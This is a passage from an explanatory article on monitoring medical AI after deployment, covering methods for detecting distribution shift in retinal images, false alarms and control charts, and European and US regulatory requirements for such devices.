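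Koch, Baumgartner and Berens tested three ways to detect changes in incoming images on 130,486 retinal images in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. The most successful method trains a second network to tell the validation images from recent ones. If it does better than guessing on images it hasn't seen, the two groups differ. The network can detect a change even when it is too inaccurate to choose which patients to refer. For example, if it correctly sorts 55% of 500 old and 500 new images, the incoming images have almost certainly changed, because guessing would do that well less than once in 500 attempts.

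The table shows how often this method detected four simulated shifts. The second network trained on 1,000 images from each group, except in the last row, where 100 were enough.

| Change in the incoming images | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower image quality, within the validated range | 47% | 81% | 100% |
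| Patients of only one sex | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Images below the validated quality range | About 100% | About 100% | 100% |

A busy clinic could therefore detect a large change in image quality within weeks. Changes in the proportion of men and women among patients were almost impossible to detect at this scale, and even with 30,000 training images the method found them only 79% of the time. The simulated shifts were also extreme, and detection rates fell when the researchers increased the share of low-quality images more gradually.

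Another method in the study uses standard statistical tests to compare the diagnostic model's outputs on old and new images. It needs no second network and detected patients with other eye diseases equally well, but it missed some subtler changes. A clinic could start with this method because it already has the outputs.

An alarm shows that the images have changed, but not whether the model now works worse. The diagnostic model in this study was equally sensitive for men and women (66%), so failing to detect a change in the proportion of men and women would probably do little harm. The model was more sensitive for patients with other eye diseases than for the rest (82% compared with 58%), although its overall accuracy was lower for them. Sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so the model could miss a much larger share of disease cases at a new clinic in a different neighbourhood.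 After an alarm, a hospital has to label some of the new images to find out whether the model's performance has dropped.

Repeated testing also creates false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would give two or three false alarms a year even if nothing had shifted. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which factories have long used for the same purpose. A chart plots a measure such as the referral rate over time, with limits for its normal variation. Wider limits cause fewer false alarms but delay the detection of real changes, so a hospital needs to decide in advance how many harmful errors it can tolerate before the chart signals a change.

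### European and American rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation governs products such as Vara's. An independent body has to assess the device before it goes on sale, and Article 83 requires the manufacturer to monitor the device's performance for as long as it is in use. For a Class IIb device, the manufacturer must also update a safety report at least once a year. The Regulation doesn't specify a test for distribution shift, so the manufacturer has to justify its own methods.

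The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system while it operates. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override its results or stop it. The Next Web reports that the EU has postponed these duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Vara presents ATMON as the oversight that the Act will require. An automatic return to full reading may help, but because Article 14 requires oversight by people, each programme will also need staff who can interpret the warnings and switch off autonomous clearing themselves.

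The US FDA authorised IDx-DR through its route for new types of device. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, which the FDA records in its public MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that this database has no way to record a change in patients or images, because such a change isn't an adverse event. A hospital's referral rate could therefore double after it buys a new camera without anyone having to report it.

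American law also lets a manufacturer agree on future changes with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan, and then make them without a new application. Such a plan could cover the threshold adjustment that Google's AI needed in London, provided it specified which local data to use and how to check the result.

IDx-DR is a locked algorithm, meaning it doesn't change with use. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* suggests that this makes it less prone to some kinds of drift, but its authors knew of no documented plan for monitoring it.
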